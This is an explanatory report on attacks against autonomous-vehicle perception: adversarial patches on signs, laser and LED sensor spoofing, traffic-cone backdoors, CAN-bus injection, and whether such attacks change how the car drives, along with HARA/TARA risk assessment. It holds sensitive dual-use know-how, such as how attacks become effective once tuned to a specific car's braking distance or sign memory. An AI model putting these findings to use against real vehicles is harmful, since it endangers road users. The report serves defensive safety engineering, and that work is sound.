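# Protecting autonomous vehicles against known vulnerabilities: defences, testing and gaps in assurance

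## How does an automated vehicle drive, and how can it be attacked?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which sensors, computers and software do some or all of the driving. The software that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration is the *driving stack*. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, at least within set conditions. Such systems already carry the public with nobody at the wheel. In September 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, opened its service to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

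Over the past decade researchers have also shown that people can mislead these vehicles with altered signs, specially made objects, laser or radio signals, and behaviour hidden in a model during training. Defending against these attacks draws on machine learning, sensor design, safety engineering and law. In one respect it is harder than defending an ordinary computer, because a car has to act on whatever its sensors pick up on a public road, where anyone can put things.

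### Levels of automation

How much a successful attack matters depends partly on whether a human is watching. The usual scale comes from the engineering society SAE International. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) names six levels, and Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of security research on the AI inside self-driving cars (the title stands for "systematization of knowledge"), spell out what each one leaves to the driver:

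- Level 0, no driving automation: the car may give warnings, but the human drives.
- Level 1, driver assistance: the system handles either steering or speed.
- Level 2, partial automation: the system handles both, and the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.
- Level 3, conditional automation: the driver may look away while the system runs within its set conditions, but must take over when it requests this.
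- Level 4, high automation: no driver is necessary, within limited conditions.
- Level 5, full automation: no driver is necessary in any driving scenario.

The term ADS covers Levels 3 to 5. A level applies to the feature in use, not the car, so the same car can run at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 0 a minute later. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it intervenes only for a moment.

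For security, the line between Level 2 and Level 3 matters most. An attentive Level 2 driver acts as a second observer, which a Level 4 robotaxi lacks, and patterns designed to confuse a camera often don't fool a person.

### From a stop sign to the brakes

In the classic modular driving stack, separate components handle separate steps, and each passes its output to the next. Suppose a car is approaching a junction with a stop sign.

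The first step is sensing. A camera records the sign as a small patch of red and white pixels. Cameras are cheap and capture colour and lettering, but they perform poorly in low light. LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and builds a cloud of 3D points from the reflections. It can detect a flat plate on a post and measure its distance precisely, but it captures very little about what the plate means. Radar uses reflected radio waves to measure distance and speed. It does this well, even in rain and fog, but its resolution is much coarser than LiDAR's. Satellite positioning, such as GPS, gives the car's absolute position, and an onboard unit that measures acceleration lets the car estimate its position when the satellite signal drops out.

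Companies differ on how many of these sensors a car needs. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 LiDAR units and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024), and the company announced in February 2026 that it would begin fully autonomous operation with the system (Waymo, 2026). Tesla, by contrast, relies on cameras alone (Fortune, 2025). Even with many sensors, a car has less redundancy for stop signs than the number suggests, because it relies mostly on cameras to read the sign's face. A stored map can help. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes maps as an additional input, a kind of memory, that frees the onboard computer to deal with what is new, such as a temporary stop sign. The map cannot help the car recognise a temporary sign, however, because the sign is not on it.

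The next part of the stack, perception, identifies and locates objects around the vehicle. A neural network processes the image and draws a box around each object, with a label and a confidence score. If the label is "stop sign" and the score is above a threshold, the sign is added to the car's model of the scene, and tracking software follows it from frame to frame.

Perception is also where *sensor fusion* happens: combining data from several sensors into one picture. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, an April 2026 systematization of attacks on vehicle perception, distinguish two main strategies. Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data before any object detection takes place, for example by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image. It lets one network learn from both sensors together, at the price of heavy computation and exact calibration. Late fusion runs a separate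 detector for each sensor and then merges the results. A typical rule projects the LiDAR box *L* into the camera image, compares it with the camera box *C*, and treats the two as one object if

IoU(*L*, *C*) = area(*L* ∩ *C*) / area(*L* ∪ *C*) > τ,

that is, if the area the boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds a chosen threshold τ.

Prediction then estimates where other road users, such as a car coming from the left, will be over the next few seconds. Planning uses the sign, the map and the predictions to plot a trajectory, which here slows the vehicle to a stop at the stop line. Control converts the trajectory into brake and steering commands, which electronic control units carry out.

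Every step takes the previous step's output as correct. If perception misses the sign, the car will drive through the junction even if the planner and the controller work flawlessly. However, a mistake by the model does not always cause the vehicle to behave wrongly. A detector that misses the sign at long range may find it in time closer up, and Shen and colleagues point out that later components such as tracking can absorb some errors.

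### Driving models that skip the steps

Many newer designs drop some or all of these boundaries. An end-to-end model is a single neural network that maps sensor data directly to a trajectory or to steering and braking values. Developers train it to imitate human driving, or let it learn by trial and error with rewards. In 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that such designs served only for demonstration, but by August 2026, Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) listed Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies developing them.

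In an end-to-end model, errors no longer accumulate across hand-built interfaces, but the model's internal workings are hard to inspect. When the input shows a stop sign, for example, the model may never produce "stop sign" as an intermediate output that an engineer or other software could check. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists the lack of any principled way to inspect the reasoning of vision-to-action models among their main weaknesses.

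Vision-language-action models add a language model to the design. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the general form as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)), where *x* is the input (images, LiDAR points, the vehicle's speed, a written instruction), *F* is a large vision-language model, and *H* is a component that converts the result into an action *a*, such as a list of points for the car to pass through. These models can follow spoken or written instructions and give reasons for a manoeuvre in words. In the single-system variant, the language model produces the action itself. In the dual-system variant, it works more slowly and supplies guidance, while a faster conventional planner computes the trajectory and can enforce physical limits.

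Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's current design, which is a hybrid. A fast encoder fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data, and a vision-language model handles rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A decoder uses both to generate trajectories, which a separate onboard layer validates. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that the vision-language part is close to what Tesla and Wayve describe, and that Waymo adds the fast fusion module. Waymo's engineering chief told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo competes with developers of such systems, but it also has unusual experience on which to base that judgement.

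The validation layer is also relevant to attacks, but it may depend on the output it is meant to check. Waymo says the model's own structured output of objects and road features makes validation possible. If a stop sign is missing from that output, the check might therefore miss it too.

### Safety, security and the threat model

Safety engineering deals with accidental harm, such as when a branch hides a sign, a sensor wears out or low sun washes out the image, while security deals with intentional harm. Nearly the same physical event can be either kind of problem. Sunlight reflected onto a road sign is a safety problem if it comes from a shop window and a security problem if someone aims it there. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and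 a classifier read it as 80 km/h.

A company can estimate the rate of accidental failures by driving a lot. An attacker, however, can look for a rare condition that breaks the system and deliberately recreate it at a busy junction. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are therefore good evidence about accidents on ordinary roads, but weak evidence about sabotage unless a fair number of people attempted it during those miles.

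Security engineers begin with a *threat model*, a description of the attacker they are defending against, because a system can be secure against one attacker but not another. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker may aim to corrupt the system's output (an integrity attack), stop the system from working in time (an availability attack) or extract private data. Integrity attacks matter most on the road. Shen and colleagues divide them by consequence into those that create a collision hazard, those that make the car break a traffic rule, and those that strand it, for instance in front of an obstacle that does not exist.

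An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where the attacker knows the model's design and training data, through gray-box to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most observe how the system responds. NIST's reason for testing under white-box assumptions, which may seem unrealistic, is that they show how a system performs in the worst case. These assumptions also include the *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

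Capability, or access, means which parts of the system an attacker can reach. NIST's list includes the training data, the model itself, its source code, and the data the model receives in use. An attacker may need an account or a stolen password to feed data to an online service, but may be able to change what a car's model receives by putting a sticker on a lamp post.

### Four kinds of attack

An evasion attack uses an input crafted to make a normally trained model err. The input can be a physical object, such as an altered stop sign, so the attacker doesn't need to touch the car or its software. Gupta and Passerone report that, under physical conditions, a widely used detector consistently misclassified stop signs altered with a method called ShapeShifter. A printed pattern optimised to mislead a vision model is called an *adversarial patch*.

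In *signal injection*, which many papers call spoofing, the attacker sends light, radio or electromagnetic energy into a sensor to make it produce false readings. An attacker with a suitable laser can add points to a LiDAR's point cloud, so that the detector registers an obstacle on an empty road. Some attacks could also be classed as evasion. GhostStripe, which Gupta and Passerone also describe, uses LED light and a camera's line-by-line scanning to put stripes across a traffic sign in the recorded image, while the sign looks ordinary to a bystander.

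A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. Without the trigger, a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests. Khan and colleagues include a study in which a traffic cone triggered a backdoor in lane detection. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the data at the time of use. On a road, an attacker can meet the second requirement by putting out a few cones.

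Intrusion through networks or software updates is the type of attack closest to ordinary hacking. The standard example is injection on the CAN bus, the internal network over which a car's control units exchange messages. An attacker who gains access to this network can send false messages. A tampered software update could go further and replace part of the driving software. *From Mechanical Lock-Picking to Autonomous Driving Deception* (Lounis, 2026) also separates attacks on a vehicle's electronics and software from attacks on its driver assistance and autonomous driving functions.

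The two groups call for different defences. Encryption, digital signatures and access control protect against intrusion by establishing that a message or update comes from someone entitled to send it, but they can't authenticate a physical object such as a stop sign, which has no signature. In an evasion attack, the camera accurately records an altered sign. In an injection attack, the LiDAR measures light that actually reached it, and in a backdoor attack, the camera records a real cone that acts as the trigger. In each case the sensor can work as designed, and the false conclusion then travels through the stack over properly secured channels. These are all *physically triggered attacks*, an umbrella term for any attack set off by an object, mark, text or signal in the vehicle's surroundings, whether the model behind the sensor is normally trained or backdoored.

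Access control can still make it harder to tamper with training data or to steal a model for study, but both happen before the attack. It does nothing when the car meets the sign or the cone. In *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2025) similarly judge that defenders usually have the advantage in the digital sphere but struggle in the physical one, where attackers can more easily act covertly.

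Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, call industry practice against "classic" attacks relatively mature, and they count CAN-bus injection, GPS spoofing and physical attacks on radar and LiDAR among these. That judgement is plausible for CAN-bus injection, but for attacks on LiDAR and radar it is harder to reconcile with the findings of Khan and colleagues, who describe defences as reactive and fragmented and observe that altering raw sensor signals bypasses protections higher in the stack.

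### What researchers have studied so far

Khan and colleagues recently reviewed research on attacks against vehicle perception. They kept 48 of 124 candidate papers, all peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025, and identified 20 attack methods in them. In 41 of the 48 studies, the attack acts on the sensor input rather than the processing behind it. Only 15 include real-world tests, and fewer still vary the weather or the light. Seven deal with perception that fuses data from multiple sensors, and several of those manipulate only one of the sensors.

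These numbers reflect where researchers have looked. Cameras, public datasets and open-source detectors are easy to obtain, and researchers can attack them without permission. Khan and colleagues explain the smaller number of fusion studies by the difficulty of attacking a fused system, which may require synchronised equipment for several sensors and access to commercial fusion software that companies rarely share. The seven papers on fusion therefore do not show whether fused systems are safe or especially weak. The studies also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Black-box attacks in the corpus mostly concern cameras, while LiDAR and radar studies tend to assume white-box knowledge, so the camera attacks are probably easier for an outsider to attempt.

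The paper's tables show two further gaps. Only three of the studies fall under data poisoning, the category that contains the traffic-cone backdoor. The targets are components of a modular stack, such as sign recognition, lane detection and object tracking, with no separate entry for end-to-end or vision-language driving models. The published evidence is most extensive for modular stacks, which parts of the industry are moving away from.

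None of this measures risk on the road, which depends on how often people attempt such attacks, how often the attempts succeed against vehicles in service, and what the vehicle does when they succeed. A tally of publications gives no information on the first and little on the others, and it presumably over-represents attacks that worked, since failed ones are harder to publish. The figure of 20 also depends on Khan and colleagues' rule that two methods are distinct if they differ in medium, target module or physical principle, and they describe completeness as "necessarily bounded by the 48-paper corpus". They also cite 617 automated-vehicle crashes reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but only as background on deployment, and they don't attribute those crashes to attacks.

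## Which demonstrated attacks lead to dangerous driving?

An attack can succeed at two levels, because a model's mistake does not always change how the car drives. *Model-level success* means that a network gives a wrong output, such as missing a stop sign in a video frame. *System-level success* means that the vehicle does something wrong, such as crossing the stop line, leaving its lane or braking for no reason. Most published attack success rates measure model-level success. Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers and judged the general lack of system-level evaluation to be an especially critical gap. When they tested attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the model-level and system-level results often contradicted each other.

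### What lies between a model error and the brakes

Tracking is the first part of the driving stack that can filter out a wrong detection. A tracker usually starts following an object only after several consecutive detections, and drops it only after several consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists typical settings. Apollo, the driving stack of the Chinese company Baidu, needs four consecutive detections to start a track and six consecutive misses to delete it, while one tracker from the research literature needs 40 misses. At 20 frames a second, six misses take 0.3 seconds and 40 take two seconds. A patch that fools the detector only in scattered frames therefore doesn't make the car lose a sign it is already tracking.

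Some cars store a sign's location until they have passed it, and a map may also list the sign. LiDAR or radar may detect an obstacle that the camera misses, although some attacks target several sensors at once. The planner or controller may then override an output that conflicts with the route.

Distance matters too. A car travelling at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *a*, needs a distance of

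*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

to stop. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of half a second and firm braking at 6 m/s², this comes to 6.9 + 16.1, or about 23 metres. Suppose an attacker hides a stationary obstacle. If perception picks it up at 40 metres, the car stops in time, however well the attack worked at 60 or 80. Hiding the obstacle matters only if it lasts until the car is closer than 23 metres. A car that first detects the obstacle at 15 metres will hit it at about 35 km/h.

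The threshold depends on the car's speed and how hard it brakes. At a gentler 3.4 m/s², the same car needs about 35 metres to stop, so the attack can still be dangerous if its effect ends earlier.

### Early evidence from a simulated car

Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to RP2, SIB and FTE, three published attacks that make a detector miss a stop sign. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four common detectors found them at each distance. They then fed those detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers. The best attack succeeded in 71% of frames at the model level, but in simulation the car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs for each setting.

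The 71% is an average over nine distance bands, and little of it is due to the attack. Most of the measured success came from distances beyond 20 metres, where the older YOLO v2 detector also missed the unaltered sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

The researchers then retuned the attacks to work between the distance at which a detector first picks up a normal sign and the distance at which the car can no longer stop. This raised the share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign by about 70 percentage points on average. One retuned attack worked in all ten runs at 35 mph, in eight at 30 mph and, after a further adjustment, in one at 25 mph. A faster car has to start braking farther away, where the sign is smaller in the image and easier to hide. Weaker braking also helped the attack. At 35 mph with Apollo's tracker settings,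 even the original version worked in 20% of runs when the car braked at 3.4 m/s², and in none at 6 m/s².

The car may also have coped better with attacks on stop signs than it would with some other attacks. In the same study, a T-shirt print designed to hide its wearer from a detector led to a collision with the pedestrian in about 47% of simulated runs without retuning and about 82% with it.

The zero result for stop signs also depends on how the simulator modelled detection, which was to decide at random in each frame whether the detector saw the sign. In real video, misses tend to come in clusters, and these clusters make a tracker drop an object. The simulation may therefore have somewhat overstated the car's safety.

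### Four production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested the same three attacks on the commercial sign-recognition systems in four recent production cars, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. The group, which overlaps with the one behind the 2023 simulations, presented the work at the NDSS security conference in 2025. To protect the manufacturers, the paper lists five models, the four tested and one decoy. The list includes the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry.

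The cars' software is secret, so the researchers designed each attack pattern on a substitute model and hoped it would also work on the cars. They tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two substitute models and five pairings of car and sign, running each three times on the roof of a parking structure, in afternoon sun, at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the driver the sign when the driver needed it. The test therefore measured the dashboard display and gives no direct evidence about braking.

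| Car | Sign | Remembers a sign after losing sight of it | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, but both were against the stop-sign function of one car. The other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the attacks' original tests on unfamiliar models. The original results did not predict which attack would do best. One of the two successful patterns came from RP2, which had succeeded in only 18.9% of those tests. FTE had succeeded in 89.8%, and reportedly against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four cars in this study.

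Wang and colleagues then found a possible reason for the low rate. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present, in every run. In what the researchers call *spatial memorization*, the car stores a sign's type and position until it has passed the place, however long that takes. An ordinary tracker keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most. A hiding attack on a car that memorizes signs has to work throughout the approach, because the car stores the sign after a single successful detection.

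Memorization can't be the whole explanation, though, because all six attacks failed on Car 1, which lacks it, and the only car the attacks fooled has it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the substitute models probably matter at least as much, but outsiders can't inspect them.

The slow speed also helped the cars spot the sign. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with just over three seconds at 35 mph, so it had roughly seven times as many chances to detect it. Each combination was also run only three times, and an attack that works one time in five will fail all three times about half the time.

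### Why a false sign is easier than a hidden one

Memorization makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real sign but easier to make the car accept a false one. Suppose a car records 20 frames on its approach, the frames are independent, and the car memorizes a sign after one detection. An attack that hides a real sign in 90% of frames will hide it in all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). An attack that produces a false sign in only 10% of frames will produce it at least once 88% of the time.

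Consecutive real frames are correlated because they show almost the same view in the same light, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If the correlation were perfect, the two figures would go back to 90% and 10%. A real car is likely to fall somewhere between no correlation and perfect correlation.

The number of detections the car needs also matters, because requiring more of them protects against false signs but makes real ones easier to hide. If the car waits for four in a row, as Apollo's tracker does, and frames are independent, the false sign would appear in fewer than 1% of approaches, but the real sign would stay hidden in more than 99%.

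Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into two measures. They divide the approach, of length *d*, into *n* stretches and record the share of frames *f*ᵢ in which the attack works in stretch *i*. A car that moves at speed *v* and needs time *t* to memorise a sign has *d*/*vt* windows in which to do so. A hiding attack has to win every window, while an appearing attack (one that creates a false sign) has to win only one:

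SysHA = ∏ *f*ᵢ^(*d*/*nvt*)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − *f*ᵢ)^(*d*/*nvt*)

SysHA estimates the system-level success of a hiding attack, and SysAA estimates that of an appearing attack. Both are calculated using a product over all *n* stretches. If an approach has two stretches, and an attack never works in the first and always works in the second, the usual average is 50% for either type of attack, whereas SysHA is 0% and SysAA is 100%.

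The researchers applied the measures to outdoor tests of printed signs. On models that the attacker knew completely, RP2's hiding success fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%, and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. On unfamiliar models, the average for the three fell from 39% to about 13%. SIB's inventors had also designed an appearing attack, which looked much weaker than their hiding attack on the usual average. With memorization taken into account, it was much more successful than the hiding attack, at 87.6% on the known model and 64.2% on unfamiliar ones. These values are calculated using formulas that treat the windows as independent. Correlation between windows would raise the hiding figures and lower the appearing ones.

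Later experiments with false signs only partly fit the prediction. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes pictures, made with an image generator, that people take for logos or graffiti but sign-recognition software reads as traffic signs. It reports 97% success against the sign recognition of production cars from two leading brands. In a simulated driving stack, the pictures caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time. Earlier false-sign attacks caused none in the same simulation, so memory alone does not make every false sign effective.

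### Whole driving agents in simulation

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked complete driving agents, the programs that do the driving in a simulator, rather than sign recognition alone. They took three open-source agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in the CARLA driving simulator, and initially left the agents' code unchanged. All three agents use cameras and no LiDAR. They assumed an attacker who knows the agent's neural network in full and can place a printed patch in the scene, but can't change the GPS signal or the rest of the software.

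Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents, but patches designed to steer it failed on the two agents with reported steering results. On a straight road, a patch made TCP's model aim left, towards the oncoming lane, but the agent never sent the matching steering command. At a right turn, another patch weakened the turn that NEAT's model planned, but the car still turned normally.

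Two modules compensated for these errors. In both TCP and NEAT, a GPS rule compares the planned path with the next GPS point on the route and, if the two diverge too far, steers towards the GPS point instead. A PID controller, a standard feedback loop, then converts the path into steering and throttle commands. When the researchers switched off TCP's GPS rule, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without its rule, probably because of its controller. According to the researchers' analysis, TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

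The GPS rule checks direction but not speed, which probably explains why it did nothing against the stopping patches. It also relies on a correct GPS signal, which the researchers assumed. But they made the attack easier by turning off lighting effects on the patches, because simulated daylight bleached the colours.

An error also has to last long enough to affect the car's driving. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) dressed simulated pedestrians in T-shirts with a red camellia pattern that a detector can mistake for a stop sign. They attacked SimLingo, a CARLA agent that uses a language model to interpret the scene. A single pedestrian wearing the pattern never stopped the car in ten runs, although the agent reported more stop signs than it did with a plain T-shirt. Two pedestrians standing still, each wearing half of the pattern, didn't stop it either.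 When the two walked beside the car and kept the pattern in view, it stopped in five of ten runs.

In control runs, the car stopped three times out of ten when the same two walking pedestrians wore an ordinary picture of a camellia, and once when they wore plain T-shirts. With so few runs, the difference between three stops with the camellia and five with the optimised pattern could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the effect of persistence than for the effect of the optimised pattern. It also shows the limits of these agents as stand-ins for real cars, because SimLingo was the only one of the toolkit's 27 that behaved properly at ordinary stop signs.

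### How errors travel to the vehicle

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that affected the vehicle's behaviour. It selects 21 papers, 18 on cars and three on drones, from 9,748 search results up to January 2024 and further papers found through citations. It classifies the attacks using 12 categories, including the model under attack, what the attacker has to know, and the results for both the model and the vehicle.

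Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe each attack as a chain that runs from what the attacker changes, through the model's input and its wrong output, to the vehicle's failure. In a *targeted* chain, the attacker chooses a model error that should produce a particular failure. For example, lines painted on a bend can reverse the steering angle that a model predicts, so that the car turns the wrong way. In an *untargeted* chain, the attacker causes arbitrary errors and sees whether the vehicle fails. One such attack, SlowTrack, fills the camera image with false objects, which delays perception. The SlowTrack paper reports crashes in 95% of cases. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider targeted chains more effective, but these require more knowledge of the system.

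The type of error largely determines the type of failure. Wrong steering predictions mostly take the car out of its lane, while missed or phantom objects cause sudden changes of speed or collisions. Only one of the 21 papers reports crashes into pedestrians.

At least 12 of the attacks come from outside the vehicle, through changes to its surroundings or interference with a sensor. Most of the others assume malware or tampered training data. Researchers ran most of the attacks in simulation, though some used a real Tesla, and they usually assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model but little or nothing about the software around it. The taxonomy leaves out papers that report no vehicle failure, so it can't show how often errors disappear before they affect driving. It also reports little research on why they do. The commercial sign tests and the CARLA Leaderboard study, both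 published after the search ended, provide part of the answer.

### Are failed attacks reassuring?

This evidence can be read as showing that published attack rates overstate the danger. Of the 30 combinations on production cars, 28 had no effect. In the main 2023 test, the untuned attacks never made the simulated car run a stop sign, although one of them sometimes did when the car braked more gently. In the CARLA Leaderboard study, a simple GPS rule defeated steering patches that had misled a model. A pattern printed from a paper and stuck on a random stop sign will most likely have no effect on a passing car.

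On the other reading, the attacks failed mostly because nobody had tuned them to the car. The 2023 simulations support this directly, since the same attacks became dangerous once the researchers took braking distance into account. The rooftop tests also support it. Testing every pattern on one car took a little over two hours, so an attacker who owned Car 2 and cared only about its stop-sign function would have found two reliable patterns in an afternoon. The effort is more worthwhile against a fleet whose cars all run the same software, because a pattern that works on one car is likely to work on the rest, at least until the next software update.

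Some attacks also work outside a simulator. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a pattern that changes as the vehicle drives. Displayed on a phone screen, the pattern steered a small test vehicle as the attacker intended in both environments tested, although such a platform differs greatly from a production car with a map and several kinds of sensor. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane within a driver's reaction time, so even an attentive driver may be too late to intervene.

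The field's history is also a reason for caution. Shen and colleagues recall a 2017 paper that concluded there was no need to worry about attacks on object detection in autonomous vehicles. Within a year, two other papers had demonstrated such attacks in the physical world.

The evidence for the first reading is fairly strong, but it concerns an average attack on an average car. A manufacturer needs to know what the best attack on its own car could do. The 6.67% average across four cars is a poor guide to that, because one function of one car failed every time against two of the six patterns. The second reading is the safer basis for engineering, even though much of its support comes from simulation. It means that a manufacturer can't count tracking, memory or a GPS rule as a defence until someone has tried to defeat it on that particular car.

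## How does a discovered vulnerability become a safety requirement?

When a manufacturer learns of an attack that might work on its cars, its engineers have to decide how serious it is and what the car must be able to do despite it. The car industry has two established methods for this: *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA), which comes from safety engineering and rates what could go wrong by accident, and *threat analysis and risk assessment* (TARA), which comes from security engineering and rates what someone could do on purpose. A deliberately altered object at the roadside calls for both, although a handbook from VDA (2025), the German car industry's association, lists them as separate methods.

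### How HARA rates a hazard

HARA is part of ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, whose current edition the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2018. Functional safety concerns harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The engineers define the *item*, meaning the system under analysis, and list the ways it could malfunction. They then combine each malfunction with a driving situation, such as failing to brake for a stationary car on a city street, and rate the combination on three scales:

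- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (a situation so unlikely that it is "incredible") to E4 (a situation that takes up more than a tenth of driving time).
- Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (fewer than nine in ten drivers could avoid the harm).

Exposure measures how often the driving situation occurs. It doesn't measure how often the system malfunctions, because HARA takes the malfunction as given.

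Together the ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), which sets how rigorous development and testing have to be. The standard gives the levels in a table, but when all the ratings are above zero, adding them gives the same result. If S + E + C is 10, the hazard is assigned level D, the strictest. A sum of 9 gives level C, 8 gives level B and 7 gives level A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A braking failure is level D if it could kill someone (S3), in traffic the car meets every day (E4), with no driver to step in (C3). The engineers then write a *safety goal*, a top-level requirement for the vehicle, and break it down into requirements for its components.

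### How TARA rates an attack

TARA is part of ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), better known as ISO/SAE 21434. It starts from *assets*, the things worth protecting, and the properties of each that an attack could compromise, such as integrity or availability. The perception system's output is an asset whose integrity matters because the planner relies on it. A *damage scenario* describes the harm to road users if that integrity is compromised. A *threat scenario* describes what could compromise it, and an *attack path* is the set of deliberate actions that would bring about the threat scenario.

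The analysts rate the impact of the damage scenario and the feasibility of the attack path, meaning how easily someone could carry it out. One method scores feasibility on five factors: the time, expertise, knowledge of the item, window of opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. The analysts combine the two ratings into a risk value, and the company decides how to treat the risk. It can avoid the risk by dropping the function, reduce it with a technical measure, share it (for example, through insurance) or retain it. If the company decides to reduce the risk, it sets a *cybersecurity goal*, the security counterpart of a safety goal.

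The choice of assets largely determines whether the analysis includes physically triggered attacks. If analysts list only control units, networks and software, no threat scenario describes a sticker on a parked car, because the sticker touches none of those assets. The standard's definitions are broad enough to cover such an attack, though. ISO/SAE define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit as part of an attack path, and a weakness can be any "characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour". A neural network's sensitivity to printed patterns fits that description.

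### A joint workflow for neural networks

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, combined the two methods for camera perception in vehicles at Level 3 and above. Their workflow has six steps:

1. Define one item for both analyses, here a neural network that turns camera images into a list of objects or a labelled image for the planner.
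2. Work out how the item's functions could degrade (HARA) and which assets need protection (TARA).
3. Identify the hazards and the threat scenarios.
4. Rate severity, exposure and controllability on one side, and impact and feasibility on the other.
5. Derive an ASIL and a security risk level.
6. Set safety goals and decide how to treat each security risk.

They applied it to five limitations of neural networks: poor generalization, heavy computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. Three threat scenarios fall under lack of robustness.

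| Threat scenario | Feasibility | Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker places a crafted object in the scene | Medium: needs physical access | High | Robust training, detection |
| An attacker uploads manipulated images to a training dataset | High: easy to inject | High | Monitoring of the dataset's integrity |
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: needs physical proximity | High | Physical robustness, adversarial training |

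Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, made without incident data or a wider panel of experts. Some of the ratings are open to dispute. Injecting bad images is easy if a dataset accepts outside contributions, but much harder if a company trains only on recordings from its own fleet. A poisoned network may also need a physical trigger on the road, which would add a step to the attack path. For the sticker attack, getting close to the car is a weak obstacle, since anyone can walk up to a parked one. Designing a pattern that works is probably harder, as the rooftop tests on production cars suggest, so the "medium" rating may be right, but for a different reason from the one in the table.

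The safety and security analyses can also rank the same weakness differently. In the paper, implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, have a fairly low safety impact but pose a higher security risk, because an attacker can provoke them with inputs that get past the vehicle's standard safety responses.

### When the attacker chooses the situation

Exposure is a sensible measure for accidents, because a rare situation gives a malfunction few chances to hurt anyone, but an attacker can create the situation deliberately. For example, an analyst might reasonably rate a car standing unlit in a traffic lane just past a bend as very rare, E1, even though someone could park a car there in a minute. With S3 and C3, the ratings add up to 7, so failing to brake for this car gets ASIL A, while the same failure in everyday traffic gets ASIL D.

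The rating falls further if the analyst counts the sticker as part of the driving situation. Hardly any car has ever encountered such a sticker, which suggests exposure class E0, and the standard requires no ASIL for E0.

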